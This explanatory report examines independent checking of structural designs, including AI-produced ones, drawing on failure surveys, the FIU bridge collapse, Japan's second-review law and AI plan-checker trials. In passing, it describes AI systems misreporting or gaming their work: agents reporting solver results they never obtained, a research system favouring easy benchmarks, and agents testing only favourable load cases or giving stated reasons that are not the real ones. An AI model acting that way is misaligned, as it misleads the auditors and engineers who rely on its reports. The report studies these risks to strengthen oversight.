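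The case for requiring an explanation is strongest for a design rationale, because a reviewer can test it against mechanics and the drawings. The evidence for requiring one is still indirect, and a fluent rationale could persuade a hurried reviewer to accept a bad design. The apartment experiments suggest two simple precautions. The tool could warn the reviewer when a design is unusual, for example when its span or loads are outside the range of the tool's training data. The reviewer could also write down their own expectations before reading the rationale. For the library, the reviewer would look at the architect's drawing and note what holds the top flange before seeing what the agent assumed.

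## How well do independent audits catch design errors?

An auditor who works from the architect's drawings has a good chance of noticing that nothing holds the library beam's top flange. It is much harder to say how often auditors catch such mistakes in real projects. Most of the evidence comes from errors that auditors missed, because those may lead to a public inquiry. When an auditor catches an error, the designer corrects a drawing and hardly anyone outside the project hears about it.

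### Surveys of structural failures

In one of the best-known surveys, a Swiss study from 1976, Matousek and Schneider investigated 800 failures from insurance companies' files and concluded that effective control could have prevented many of them (reported in Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, 2014, *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*). *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (Fraczek, 1979) gathered 275 errors from consulting engineers and government agencies in North America. Of these, 39 were discovered through a collapse and 172 through cracks, leaks, sagging or other distress, so damage revealed 77% of the errors. *Analysis of structural failures in timber structures* (Frühwald) traced about half of the failures to the designer and a quarter to people on the building site.

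These surveys make design a sensible place to look for errors, but they cannot show how many errors audits already stop. In a hypothetical example, engineers in two countries make the same number of serious mistakes. Country A audits every design and country B audits none. In both, one in ten of the remaining errors causes a failure.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious design errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
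| Errors that auditors catch | 900 | 0 |
| Failures | 10 | 100 |
| Failures that investigators think a further check would have prevented | 6 | 60 |
| Result of the survey | 60% preventable | 60% preventable |

The two surveys give the same result, even though audits prevent 90 failures in country A and none in country B. Investigators also know which joint broke, whereas an auditor has to find the faulty one among hundreds that are sound.

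The source of the cases matters too. Terwel and colleagues compared three Dutch collections with 741 cases in all:

| Source | Cases | Main cause arose in the design phase |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports | 189 | 61% |
| Arbitration awards | 151 | 26% |
| Articles in a construction newspaper | 401 | 15% |

In 84% of the confidential reports, someone found the mistake in time to prevent damage. Local building control officers sent in nearly 70% of these reports. Of the three collections, this one therefore has the most successful checks, and it is also the one where design is blamed most. Someone who read only the newspaper cases might conclude that checking designs hardly matters. All three collections are tiny compared with the 20,000 building mistakes that Dutch researchers estimate happen every year.

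It is also unclear whether design errors are becoming more common. Lawrence (2023), writing for the engineering firm Arup in *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority*, says that confidential reports and legal claims suggest they are. But reports could also rise because engineers are more willing to report mistakes, and claims because clients are more willing to sue.

### Experiments with planted errors

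A better method is to hide known errors in a set of calculations and count how many the checkers find. The Australian researchers Stewart and Melchers did this in the 1980s. For *Human error in structural reliability IV efficiency in design checking*, they gave practising structural engineers wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame that contained several planted errors. They examined how detection varied with the size of the error, its effect on the design and the time the engineer spent, and found that existing mathematical models of checking were too simple. In *Checking Models in Structural Design* (1989), they proposed separate models for engineers who check their own work, independent engineers who check the details, and engineers who only look over the design as a whole. They described their results as preliminary.

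Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, review this work and what followed. One of Stewart's surveys, of 25 small design tasks, found an average error rate of 0.0163 per task. If a design takes 100 such tasks and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − 0.0163)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 81%

The true chance is probably somewhat lower, because Stewart found that errors cluster, which leaves more designs error-free. Many of these errors would also be too small to matter. But even a competent engineer should expect to make some mistakes in a full set of calculations.

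In *Error control in member design*, Stewart and Melchers then simulated the design of a steel rafter and concluded that two separate checks are often enough to virtually eliminate failures due to human error. Checks were most useful when each caught between 60% and 90% of errors. Two independent checks would miss 16% of errors at the lower rate and 1% at the higher one. Ren and colleagues cite two other models with favourable results. In one, adding a supervisor's check to the designer's own cut a beam's probability of failure by a factor of about 2.4. In the other, the best number of checks, after allowing for their cost, was one or two.

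These results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how often a checker would notice an error. The underlying surveys also mostly tested small tasks, such as looking up a value in a table or doing a one-step calculation. A missing snowdrift or a floor on rubber strips is a different kind of error, because no line in the calculation is wrong.

Authorities could collect better data without waiting for a collapse. Suppose two auditors examine the same designs separately. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The second auditor found 8 of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If the second auditor also found two-thirds of all the errors, the total is:

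12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The two auditors found 14 errors between them, so about one remains. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. It underestimates the total if both auditors overlook the same errors, so it would work better with planted errors of the kinds that auditors tend to miss.

*Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (STRUCTURE magazine, 2006) draws on interviews with 35 structural engineers, who described 87 examples of unreasonable results and how they had spotted them or would do so. In 23 of the examples, they compared two approaches, such as a hand calculation and a computer result. This modestly supports requiring auditors to do separate calculations.

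### The Florida International University bridge

On 15 March 2018, a new footbridge at Florida International University fell onto a road, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. The project's rules had required an outside firm to check the design. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had miscalculated both the load on one joint and the joint's strength. It also found that an inadequate peer review by another firm, Louis Berger, contributed to the collapse.

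The bridge's 53-metre main span was a concrete truss with a single row of diagonals down the middle. According to the NTSB's accident report, investigators found no other design like it. If a joint at the end of that row failed, the load had no other path to the ground.

At the joint that failed, a diagonal called member 11 met the deck at about 32 degrees, so it pushed towards the end of the bridge as well as down. The builders had cast the deck first and the diagonals later, so this push had to cross a seam between two layers of concrete. Construction Dive reported that the load on the joint was almost double what FIGG had calculated. FIGG's design put about 31 square centimetres of reinforcing steel across the seam under member 11. After the collapse, the Federal Highway Administration found that the seam needed roughly 84 more. Some of FIGG's computer models had given reasonable values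 for the load, but its engineers did not use them for this joint.

An outside auditor should have had a good chance of finding this error, since ordinary models could produce the correct load. The NTSB's account of the review explains why Louis Berger missed it.

| | What the rules required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A firm that took no part in the design | FIGG planned to use another of its own offices until the state transport department objected |
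| Competence | State approval for complex concrete bridges, which takes at least three engineers with five years' experience of such work | The state had turned down Louis Berger's application in 2013, but its website wrongly listed the firm as approved |
| Scope | The finished bridge and the stages of its construction | Louis Berger modelled only the finished bridge and did not analyse the joints |
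| Comments | A list of the reviewer's comments and the designer's answers with the 90% plans | The state agreed to accept the 90% plans for the main structure without it |
| Certificate | A sealed statement that the plans met all the requirements | Louis Berger's engineer signed it |

Louis Berger first bid $110,000 for the work and warned FIGG that a lower fee might mean less effort. Two other firms had bid $85,000 and $63,000. A day later, Louis Berger agreed to do the same work for $61,000 and in seven weeks instead of ten. After the collapse, its engineer told investigators that analysing the construction stages would have taken much more time than the firms had agreed on. At the start, the engineer had suggested analysing the joints, but FIGG had not agreed to the budget or time for it.

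Both omissions were critical. A typical solver model of a truss treats each member as a line and each joint as a point, so it can give the right force in every member without showing whether the concrete at the joint can carry it. The bridge also fell before it was finished, when the main span stood alone on its two piers. A model of the completed bridge, with the second span joined to the main one, does not represent that condition.

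There was a second chance to catch the error. Workers heard a loud crack on 24 February, when they removed the temporary supports, and the damage grew much worse after the span was in place. FIGG's remedy was to tighten the steel rods in member 11 again. Nobody independent reviewed that plan, which the NTSB also lists among the causes. A short calculation would have raised doubts. If the rods pull with a force T along a member at 32 degrees, then:

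Extra push along the seam: T cos 32° = 0.85T

Extra force clamping the seam: T sin 32° = 0.53T

Tightening the rods increases the push on the joint 1.6 times as fast as the clamping force. The US bridge code assumes that friction on a deliberately roughened joint is at most equal to the clamping force, and the builders had not roughened this one. By this simple measure, the tightening that workers were doing when the bridge collapsed would have added more load to the joint than resistance.

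### More checks or wider ones

FIGG had its own quality control, Louis Berger reviewed the plans and the state checked Louis Berger's paperwork. On the simple assumption that each check catches a fixed share of all errors, three checks should have been very effective. But a check can catch only errors in the parts of the design it covers. Suppose it covers a share s of the serious errors and catches a share e of those. If k independent checks all cover the same parts, the share they miss is:

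(1 − s) + s(1 − e)ᵏ

With s at 70% and e at 80%, the results are:

| Audit | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| One check that covers 70% of the errors | 44% |
| Two checks that cover the same 70% | 33% |
| Three checks that cover the same 70% | 31% |
| One check that covers 95% | 24% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one broad audit can be more useful than three narrow ones. A regulator that responds to a collapse by requiring another sign-off may gain very little.

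Joints and late changes deserve particular attention. Terwel and colleagues describe five balconies that collapsed in Maastricht in 2003, killing two people. The designers had moved a supporting column towards the edge of the slabs for appearance, which put it on a small concrete ridge. Someone later made the lowest slab thinner to save money, and the ridge broke. A criminal court fined the engineer of record €22,500 for not adequately checking the ridge's details or investigating cracks in it. The wall of the Sleipner A platform also failed near its end, where it met the neighbouring walls. In all three cases, the weak point was a place that an overall model of the structure can easily misrepresent.

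### Japan's compulsory second review

Unlike the Florida designers, who made an honest mistake, Hidetsugu Aneha deliberately deceived building inspectors in Japan. He was known for designing condominium blocks at very low cost, which he did by leaving out steel and altering the computer output so that the buildings appeared to meet the earthquake rules. *Incidence of Strict Quality Standards* (Kawaguchi, Murao and Kambayashi, 2012) counts 20 condominium blocks and a hotel that he designed between 1997 and 2005. Local governments or licensed private agencies had to approve every building before construction, but the inspectors accepted the false output. The fraud was discovered only because another architect happened to come across one of the projects and reported it.

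The inspectors could have rerun the calculations or compared the amount of steel with that in similar buildings. Either check would probably have exposed designs that used so little steel. The printed results gave them no reason to do either check, because they looked like those for a safe building.

A revised Building Standards Act took effect in June 2007. Sumi (2007), in *Revised Building Standard Law and the Present Conditions of the Correspondence*, lists more detailed technical provisions, a new system for judging structural calculations, fresh government certification of calculation programs, and stricter examination and inspection. Separate bodies now carry out the second review, and the Act provides for a qualifying examination for the reviewers (Japanese Law Translation version). Kawaguchi and colleagues report that, in practice, architects also had to use approved software and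 submit their original data so that the inspection agency could reproduce the results.

The change disrupted the building industry at once. Housing starts fell by 44% in September and 35% in October from a year earlier, according to The Tokyo Reporter. They fell by 27% in November, to 84,252, according to The Japan Times' *slowdown in housing starts* (2008), which also reported that many construction firms had gone bankrupt. Starts for the whole year totaled about 1.1 million, according to CS Japan, a US government trade office. Some of the disruption was due to how the government introduced the law. Sumi writes that the law made no essential technical change, and blames part of the confusion on too little publicity.

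Other costs lasted longer. Kawaguchi and colleagues compared places where condominiums are common with places where they are not, and estimated that the law raised the wages of top-grade architects in Tokyo by 38%, though their total hours did not increase. Condominium prices in the Tokyo area rose by 15% relative to detached houses. A compulsory audit may therefore cost much more than the auditors' fees if few people are qualified to do one.

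The economists did not measure whether the buildings became safer. The absence of another scandal would prove little, since the Aneha fraud went unnoticed for years. Researchers could compare similar buildings approved before and after June 2007 once both have been through the same strong earthquake. A quicker measure would be how many calculations the second reviewers send back, and why. The government has since stopped requiring the second review for small wooden buildings that meet certain conditions, according to Canada Wood's *How Japan's New Energy-Saving Standards Will Impact Timber Construction*.

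Japan's remedy would work very well against AI agents that report solver results they never obtained, because an auditor who reruns the original file will find out. However, a rerun would not have caught the error in the library beam, because the original file already contained the mistaken assumption about the floor.

### What changes when an AI system made the design

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. In aviation, people using conventional automation have overlooked problems that the system did not flag and followed incorrect advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of the bias with AI too, including in medical diagnosis, though the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

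In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Annotation is far simpler than engineering, but auditors have a similar and probably stronger incentive to accept what they are given. An auditor can accept a beam by signing, but rejecting it means writing out the reasons, arguing with the designer and perhaps delaying construction. An authority could make the effort more equal by requiring the auditor's own calculations in either case, as Singapore does for key structural elements.

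Mishra and colleagues' study of used-car prices and the survey of software developers are not reassuring either, but neither tested independent auditors.

*Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026) describes a case closer to engineering design, in which a physicist worked with an AI system on ideas for a detector at a proposed particle collider. The system was good at surveying options quickly, making estimates and organising the material, but the physicist had to correct an estimate that was off by a factor of two, circular reasoning about how to monitor an instrument, and technologies that did not suit their purpose. The paper concludes that unchecked AI analysis would contain significant errors. It reports the errors the physicist caught, but nobody planted errors to measure how many the physicist missed.

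Errors are harder for auditors to catch in well-organised documents. An experienced checker will look more closely at part of a design if the notation is muddled or a drawing disagrees with the calculation. An AI system can present a bad calculation as tidily as a good one, so auditors lose a useful warning. They would do better to choose what to examine by how much harm an error there could cause, starting with the joints whose failure would bring down the structure.

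How well an audit catches errors also depends on how much work the auditor has. Yu and colleagues expect systems like theirs to let small teams explore thousands of concepts before building anything. The auditor would normally see only the chosen concept, but *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) warns that an abundance of AI-generated designs may make choosing harder. Revisions add to the auditor's work more directly. An agent can answer an auditor's comments overnight with a new design, which may change members the auditor has already approved. If a full check takes one engineer seven weeks, or 280 hours, fully checking five such revisions would take 1,400 hours. An audit rule could require the designer to freeze the approved parts and list every change.

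AI systems may also make errors that auditors do not expect. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested The AI Scientist v2, a system that proposes and runs machine-learning research. The system generated 1,000 research ideas with information about the best published results on each benchmark, and 1,000 without. Benchmarks were named in 350 ideas from the first group and 308 from the second. Among these, the system showed a marked preference for easier benchmarks, on which existing methods already scored highly, when it had the information.

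An engineering agent might analyse a truss it designed only under the load cases that the truss handles best. Every reported result could be correct, and an auditor who repeated the agent's tests would find nothing wrong. Human designers also favour certain load cases, but auditors know their habits from long experience and have had little time to learn an agent's.

### Loss of skill among reviewers

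An engineer who has sized many trusses can often see that a diagonal looks too thin before doing any arithmetic. If AI systems do the sizing, younger engineers may never acquire that judgement, and experienced ones may lose it. In an EASA (2025) survey on AI ethics, aviation professionals worried that human knowledge and abilities could degrade if AI took over tasks. The survey doesn't show that skills have declined, and it was about aviation operations rather than design.

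The nature of the work could also drive good reviewers away. *DUCTILE* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs engineering analyses, which its developers tried out with two engineers. The paper points to software engineering, where AI agents have reportedly taken away the pleasure of solving small problems and left people with an exhausting "hollow supervision role". It is too early to know whether structural engineers will have the same experience, and a trial with two engineers is too small to settle the question.

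Audits may slow the loss of skill if auditors have to do their own calculations. An auditor stays in practice by building a separate model of every tenth roof, but not by reading an agent's summaries. After the Sleipner A platform sank, engineers could design its replacement with older hand methods only because enough of them still knew how to use them.

### Which features of an audit matter most

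The evidence is strongest on the scope of the audit. Louis Berger built its own computer model, as advocates of audits would want, but missed the fatal error because it left out the joints and the construction stages. A standard should therefore list what the auditor must examine, including connections, temporary stages and any later change to a safety-critical part. The certificate should also state what the auditor did not analyse. If Louis Berger's engineer had been required to write "joints not checked" above the signature, the university and the state could have asked why.

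Standards also have good reason to require that auditors do a separate calculation, using loads and assumptions they choose themselves. Engineers often find errors by comparing two approaches, and Japan's inspectors might have exposed Aneha much earlier if they had done their own calculations. For an AI-derived design, the auditor should finish this calculation before reading the agent's results, to limit automation bias.

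Time and competence are harder to write into a rule. The Florida review had too little of both, but one case cannot show how much either would have helped. Stewart and Melchers included both time and experience in their models of checking. The NTSB found that the engineer who reviewed the bridge had recognised at the start that the joints needed analysis, which suggests that the budget did more harm than a lack of knowledge. An authority could set a minimum fee or number of hours based on the structure's complexity, as Bavaria does with fees, and check the auditor's qualifications directly instead of relying on a website.

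The auditor's power to refuse approval has the least direct evidence behind it. Louis Berger's engineer could have withheld the certificate but signed it. An auditor is more likely to use that power if the designer does not control the fee and construction cannot start without the signature. The authority also has to insist on getting the documents it asked for. Florida waived the requirement for the reviewer's comments on the 90% plans, when the designers could still have changed the joint on paper.

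## Must the auditor be human?

The engineer who reviewed the Florida footbridge suggested analysing its joints, but the budget did not cover it. An AI system could perhaps have analysed every joint overnight at little cost. The audit rules in Britain, Bavaria and Singapore nevertheless rely on qualified people.

Two separate reasons support requiring a human auditor. The first is that people may catch errors that AI systems miss. Researchers can test this, and it may stop being true as AI improves. The second is that somebody must be accountable when an audit goes wrong. That would still be true even if AI caught more errors than any engineer, but accountability may not require a person to do the checking.

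### AI plan checkers in 2026

City permit offices mostly use AI to screen applications before their own staff review them. The most detailed evaluation by an authority is the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, which covers a 2025 trial on houses and other small residential buildings. CivCheck uses AI to read the plans and then applies fixed rules to what it has read.

In one test, the tool looked for missing or incomplete documents in 29 applications for which city staff had already recorded 90 reasons for rejection. Its settings covered 55 of these reasons, and it found 48 of those 55, or 87%. It also flagged four missing land surveys that the staff had deliberately waived. One of those sites had steep slopes, which normally require a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement.

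In another test, city reviewers examined 57 applications as usual and then looked at CivCheck's results on zoning and building rules. Across 1,262 checks, the tool agreed with the reviewers' final decisions 91.7% of the time. In 6.4% of checks it passed something that the reviewers wanted corrected, and in 1.9% it raised a needless flag. A high agreement rate can hide poor detection, because most items on a plan are usually fine. With the same three percentages, the share of faults caught depends on how many faults there were:

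| For every 1,000 checks | If 100 items are faulty | If 300 items are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reviewers | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Needless flags | 19 | 19 |
| Faults missed | 64 | 64 |
| Faults caught | 36 | 236 |
| Share of faults caught | 36% | 79% |

The trial also provides little evidence about structural safety. Only two of the 67 compliance checks were structural, on design criteria and foundation drainage, and the city's structural reviewers were more sceptical of the tool than their colleagues were. Seattle recommended a larger pilot limited to checking that applications are complete. The city also treated its reviewers' decisions as correct, so a real error that only the tool flagged would have counted as a false alarm. The trial therefore could not show whether the tool was ever better than the staff.

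Other authorities have published less. Toronto launched a similar tool in August (City of Toronto, 2026). Applicants may choose whether to use it, and city staff still do a full technical review and make all final decisions, according to the city's *Building Permit Application Pre-Check*. The City of Austin calls its own pre-check, which is not a language model, "highly accurate" without giving a figure. Everett, near Seattle, is expanding a pilot, according to Seattle DJC's *Everett expands AI tech test to speed housing permits*. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind tool cut the time councils in England spend assessing householder planning applications by up to 58%. That is the developer's figure for speed, and planning permission is separate from whether a building will stand up.

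Some engineering firms use AI earlier, to check their own drawings. Engineering News-Record's *Construction Quality Startup Structured AI Raises $4.2M Seed Round* describes a tool that checks entire drawing sets before a senior engineer reviews them. The engineering firm Syska Hennessy has been testing the tool and has invested in the startup. In electronics, *Can AI Really Review a Schematic?* (2026), a vendor's article in Electronic Design, argues that generative AI can find errors that rule-based checkers miss, but is useful to engineers only if they can trace each conclusion to the schematic. Independent error rates for commercial tools like these are hard to find.

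AI auditors can misread drawings. *AECV-Bench* (2026), a January test of AI models on architectural and engineering drawings, found them fairly good at extracting text but poor at counting doors and windows, whose symbols vary between drawings. A strip of rubber under a joist is also just a few lines on a drawing, and an AI auditor that overlooked it would pass the library beam. Newer models may read symbols better. Using AI only to read the drawings would limit its errors to that step. *Automatic Building Code Review* (2025) describes agents that extract a building's data and pass it to COMcheck, a conventional program from the US Department of Energy. COMcheck gives the same answer every time for the same data, but wrong data would still produce a wrong answer.

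### Planted errors

Planting errors gives better estimates of detection rates, as in Stewart and Melchers' work on wind-load calculations. Published tests of this kind are hard to find for AI reviewers of structural designs, but some recent ones use scientific papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93, so adding a second system can help a great deal.

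The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. That is worrying because engineering errors can also be omissions, such as a missing snow load. But people overlook omissions too. For example, the structural design of the Hotel New World left out the building's own weight. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system could have raised its score by flagging almost everything.

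How people set up a tool can matter as much as which tool they choose. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code caught 61% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers when it followed a structured review, and 29% when it reviewed them freely. On machine-learning papers, the figures were 73% and 34%.

None of this shows that engineers catch errors in a roof or a bridge that AI would miss. To find out, researchers would have to give engineers and AI systems the same flawed designs. For now, a human auditor's clearest advantage is being able to get information that isn't in the documents. Seattle's staff, for example, consulted the city's geotechnical team before waiving the survey on the steep site. An auditor who is unsure how the library's joists meet the steel can phone the architect.

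### Why a second AI may repeat the first one's mistake

A standard could replace the human auditor with a second AI system from another company, but separate designers, human or AI, often make the same mistakes.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the classic experiment. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the rest gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, one would expect only about 126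 such inputs, given the programs' individual failure rates.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. One of these shared faults was in the test for whether three radar points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of geometry, not the specification, which they had tested and corrected beforehand. They cautioned that their result came from one small problem and might not extend to others.

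*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five coding agents, running models from several companies, produced 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, written in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. The most common fault was again geometric. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Using different programming languages gave little protection. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the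 same inputs.

Redundancy still helped. Having the programs vote in groups of three removed mistakes that only one program made, though not the shared ones. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

A disagreement between auditor and designer is enough to prompt a review, so the auditor does not need to outvote the designer. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which the signals turn red if two programs give different results. A second AI system could likewise refer every disagreement about a design to an engineer. This check would miss any error that both systems made, such as failing to account for wind moving snow.

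Language models also share mistakes on questions that need more judgement than programming does. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

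Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. With k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

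The same measure was about 4 to 6 for people, who also repeat each other's mistakes, but less often. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

The correlation also shows what a second checker is worth. If two checkers each miss a share q of the errors, the share that both miss is:

q² + φq(1 − q)

If each checker misses 30% of errors (q = 30%), two independent checkers would both miss 9%. They would both miss about 17% at Kohli's correlation of 0.391, and 30% if they always failed together. The models in Kohli's study are no longer current and the task was not engineering, so the 17% figure only illustrates the size of the effect.

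Requiring the AI auditor to come from a different vendor than the AI designer may not make their mistakes much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, which supports such a rule. But it also found that more accurate models, which auditors would want to use, made more similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when models made rough numerical estimates, errors were not clearly more similar within a model family than across families.

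Models may also overrate their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. An AI auditor with the same preference might too readily approve a truss that its own model had designed, or reject an engineer's correction to it. Epoch's tasks did not include structural design, so the size of the bias there is unknown.

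### What accountability adds

If AI checkers caught more errors than engineers do, detection would no longer be a reason to require a human auditor, but accountability would still be useful in other ways. An engineer must earn a licence before auditing and can lose it after a careless audit. An authority can ban a program too, but the threat of a ban does not make the program check more carefully. Liability also lets victims sue the auditor, which matters because toolmakers usually disclaim responsibility for their tools' output.

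It is less clear that a human must hold the power to refuse approval. Software can stop a project automatically, much as the Swedish signals stop a train, and the risk of losing a client does not affect its output. But somebody has to decide when a rule does not fit the case, as Seattle's staff did with the basement, and answer for the decision if it proves wrong. Somebody also controls the software. During Seattle's trial, CivCheck's staff adjusted its checks to match the reviewers' interpretations. That was sensible with the city supervising, but a vendor whose customers are designers would have a reason to adjust its checks so that more designs pass.

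Investigators can also question a responsible person afterwards, as they did with Louis Berger's engineer. They might learn from an AI system's logs that it had skipped a bridge's joints, but the reasons it wrote for doing so might not be the real ones.

None of these uses requires a human to do the calculations. A company can hold accreditation, carry insurance and pay a fine, and Singapore already accredits checking organisations as well as individuals. A legislature could let such an organisation audit designs with AI and hold it liable for the result. The legislature would probably want a named engineer as well, since a company cannot go to prison and may not have enough money to compensate the victims of a collapse. Accountability is therefore a good reason to require a responsible person, but a weaker reason to require that person to examine the design.

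### A signature without an examination

That distinction leads to an obvious compromise, in which an AI system does the audit and an engineer signs it. Critics can reply that a signature without a real examination adds accountability but not safety. For example, an engineer who has half an hour to approve an AI checker's 300-page report on the gymnasium roof can spend only six seconds on each page.

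The critics are mostly right. Liability prevents accidents by making people careful, but an engineer with six seconds a page cannot practically be careful, so the signature mainly determines who takes the blame. Requiring it can still help, because an engineer who is liable for the tool's mistakes has a reason to ask how often it makes them, and to refuse to sign if nobody knows. But a regulator could investigate the tool once for everyone, with far better information than each engineer has.

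A standard could also tie the signature to specific work, such as a separate calculation of the most critical members and joints.

### Three ways to divide the work

| | Who examines what the AI did not flag? | Main weakness | Who answers for the audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | The auditor | Too little time to examine everything | The auditor |
| Human with AI checker | The auditor | The auditor may lean on the AI's results | The auditor |
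| AI checker with human sign-off | Nobody | Errors that the AI misses go straight through | An engineer who may have had no real chance to find them |

The difference between the last two rows may matter more than the quality of the AI. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food-assistance payments. In one arrangement, people followed up only the errors that AI flagged, and in the other, they also carried out ordinary reviews.

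| Share of detectable errors that AI flags | Jurisdictions that meet the target with AI-only review | With combined review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

Combined review with the weaker AI did better than AI-only review with the perfect one, because the simulation included types of error that AI could not detect. The numbers depend on assumptions about benefit payments, but the same reasoning applies to a design whose drawings leave out a load. If the AI system cannot detect the omission, improving it at everything else will not help.

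On present evidence, the best auditor for a safety-critical design is a human with an AI checker. The AI can examine every joint while the engineer draws up a separate list of loads. Seattle's reviewers finished their own review before they saw the tool's results, and an auditor could do the same.

### What to measure before AI does the examining

Before a standard allows an AI checker with human sign-off, somebody should test the checker on planted errors in designs of the kind it will audit. The results should give separate detection rates for arithmetic errors, wrong assumptions, omissions and conflicts between drawings. If 90 of 100 planted errors were in arithmetic, a checker could score 90% without finding a single missing load. Human auditors should examine the same designs, to show whether the AI system is at least as good as the people it would replace. The test also needs to be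 large, because a score of 71 out of 100, like that of Litvak's best system, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 80%.

An engineer has to deal with every false alarm, and one who has just dismissed a dozen in a row may dismiss a real problem. Suppose a building has 1,000 items to check, five of them seriously wrong. A checker that catches four of the five and needlessly flags 2% of the sound items will raise about 24 flags, of which 20 are mistaken.

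The standard should also require a test for mistakes that the checker shares with the AI systems that produce designs. Researchers could count the errors that both miss and compare the total with what their separate error rates would predict if they failed independently, as Knight and Leveson did. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring both how differently AI-written programs are built and whether they fail on the same inputs. The second measure is the one that matters for an audit, because two very different checkers can overlook the same snowdrift.

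The signing engineer's contribution is the most neglected thing to measure. An authority could measure it by taking errors that the AI checker missed, planting them in designs that engineers are asked to sign, and withdrawing those designs before anyone builds from them. Airports test their screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. If the engineers catch almost none of the errors, the authority should treat the arrangement as an audit by AI alone and decide whether the checker's detection rate is good enough.

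Any approval of an AI checker should apply only to the version and set-up that passed the tests. Claude Code's detection rate on the astrophysics papers more than doubled with a structured review. A vendor's update could also lower a checker's detection rate without anyone on the project noticing.

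## Can a rule be drawn and staffed?

A rule on AI-derived designs must define which designs it covers, and it needs enough qualified people to apply it. California's legislature ran into both problems in 2025 and 2026 with two bills on AI in critical infrastructure, neither of which became law. The second, SB 1011, originally required a licensed engineer to approve engineering decisions made by high-risk automated systems, but lost that requirement after about ten weeks.

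### SB 833, the first attempt

State senator Jerry McNerney wrote both bills. SB 833 covered state agencies that run infrastructure such as dams, water systems and emergency services. An early text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), stated an intent to ban AI from making or carrying out plans for such infrastructure. By July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), the ban had been replaced by a requirement that a person would have to monitor each AI system in real time and approve its proposed actions in advance. If the agency's own oversight staff decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive", they could review the system's actions periodically instead. This exception was wide, because almost any approval step disrupts a system meant to act by itself.

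The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) then estimated that it might cost state agencies tens of millions of dollars a year. The Office of Emergency Services expected to need six full-time staff, at about $2.6 million a year including training and software, after a more expensive first year. That is over $430,000 a year for each post. The state fire department reported that people already oversaw its AI tools, but could not say what this cost. An Assembly committee was still holding the bill after a hearing in August 2026.

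### SB 1011 as introduced

DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* that McNerney introduced SB 1011 on 10 February 2026 as a second try. This time the bill covered gas and electricity utilities.

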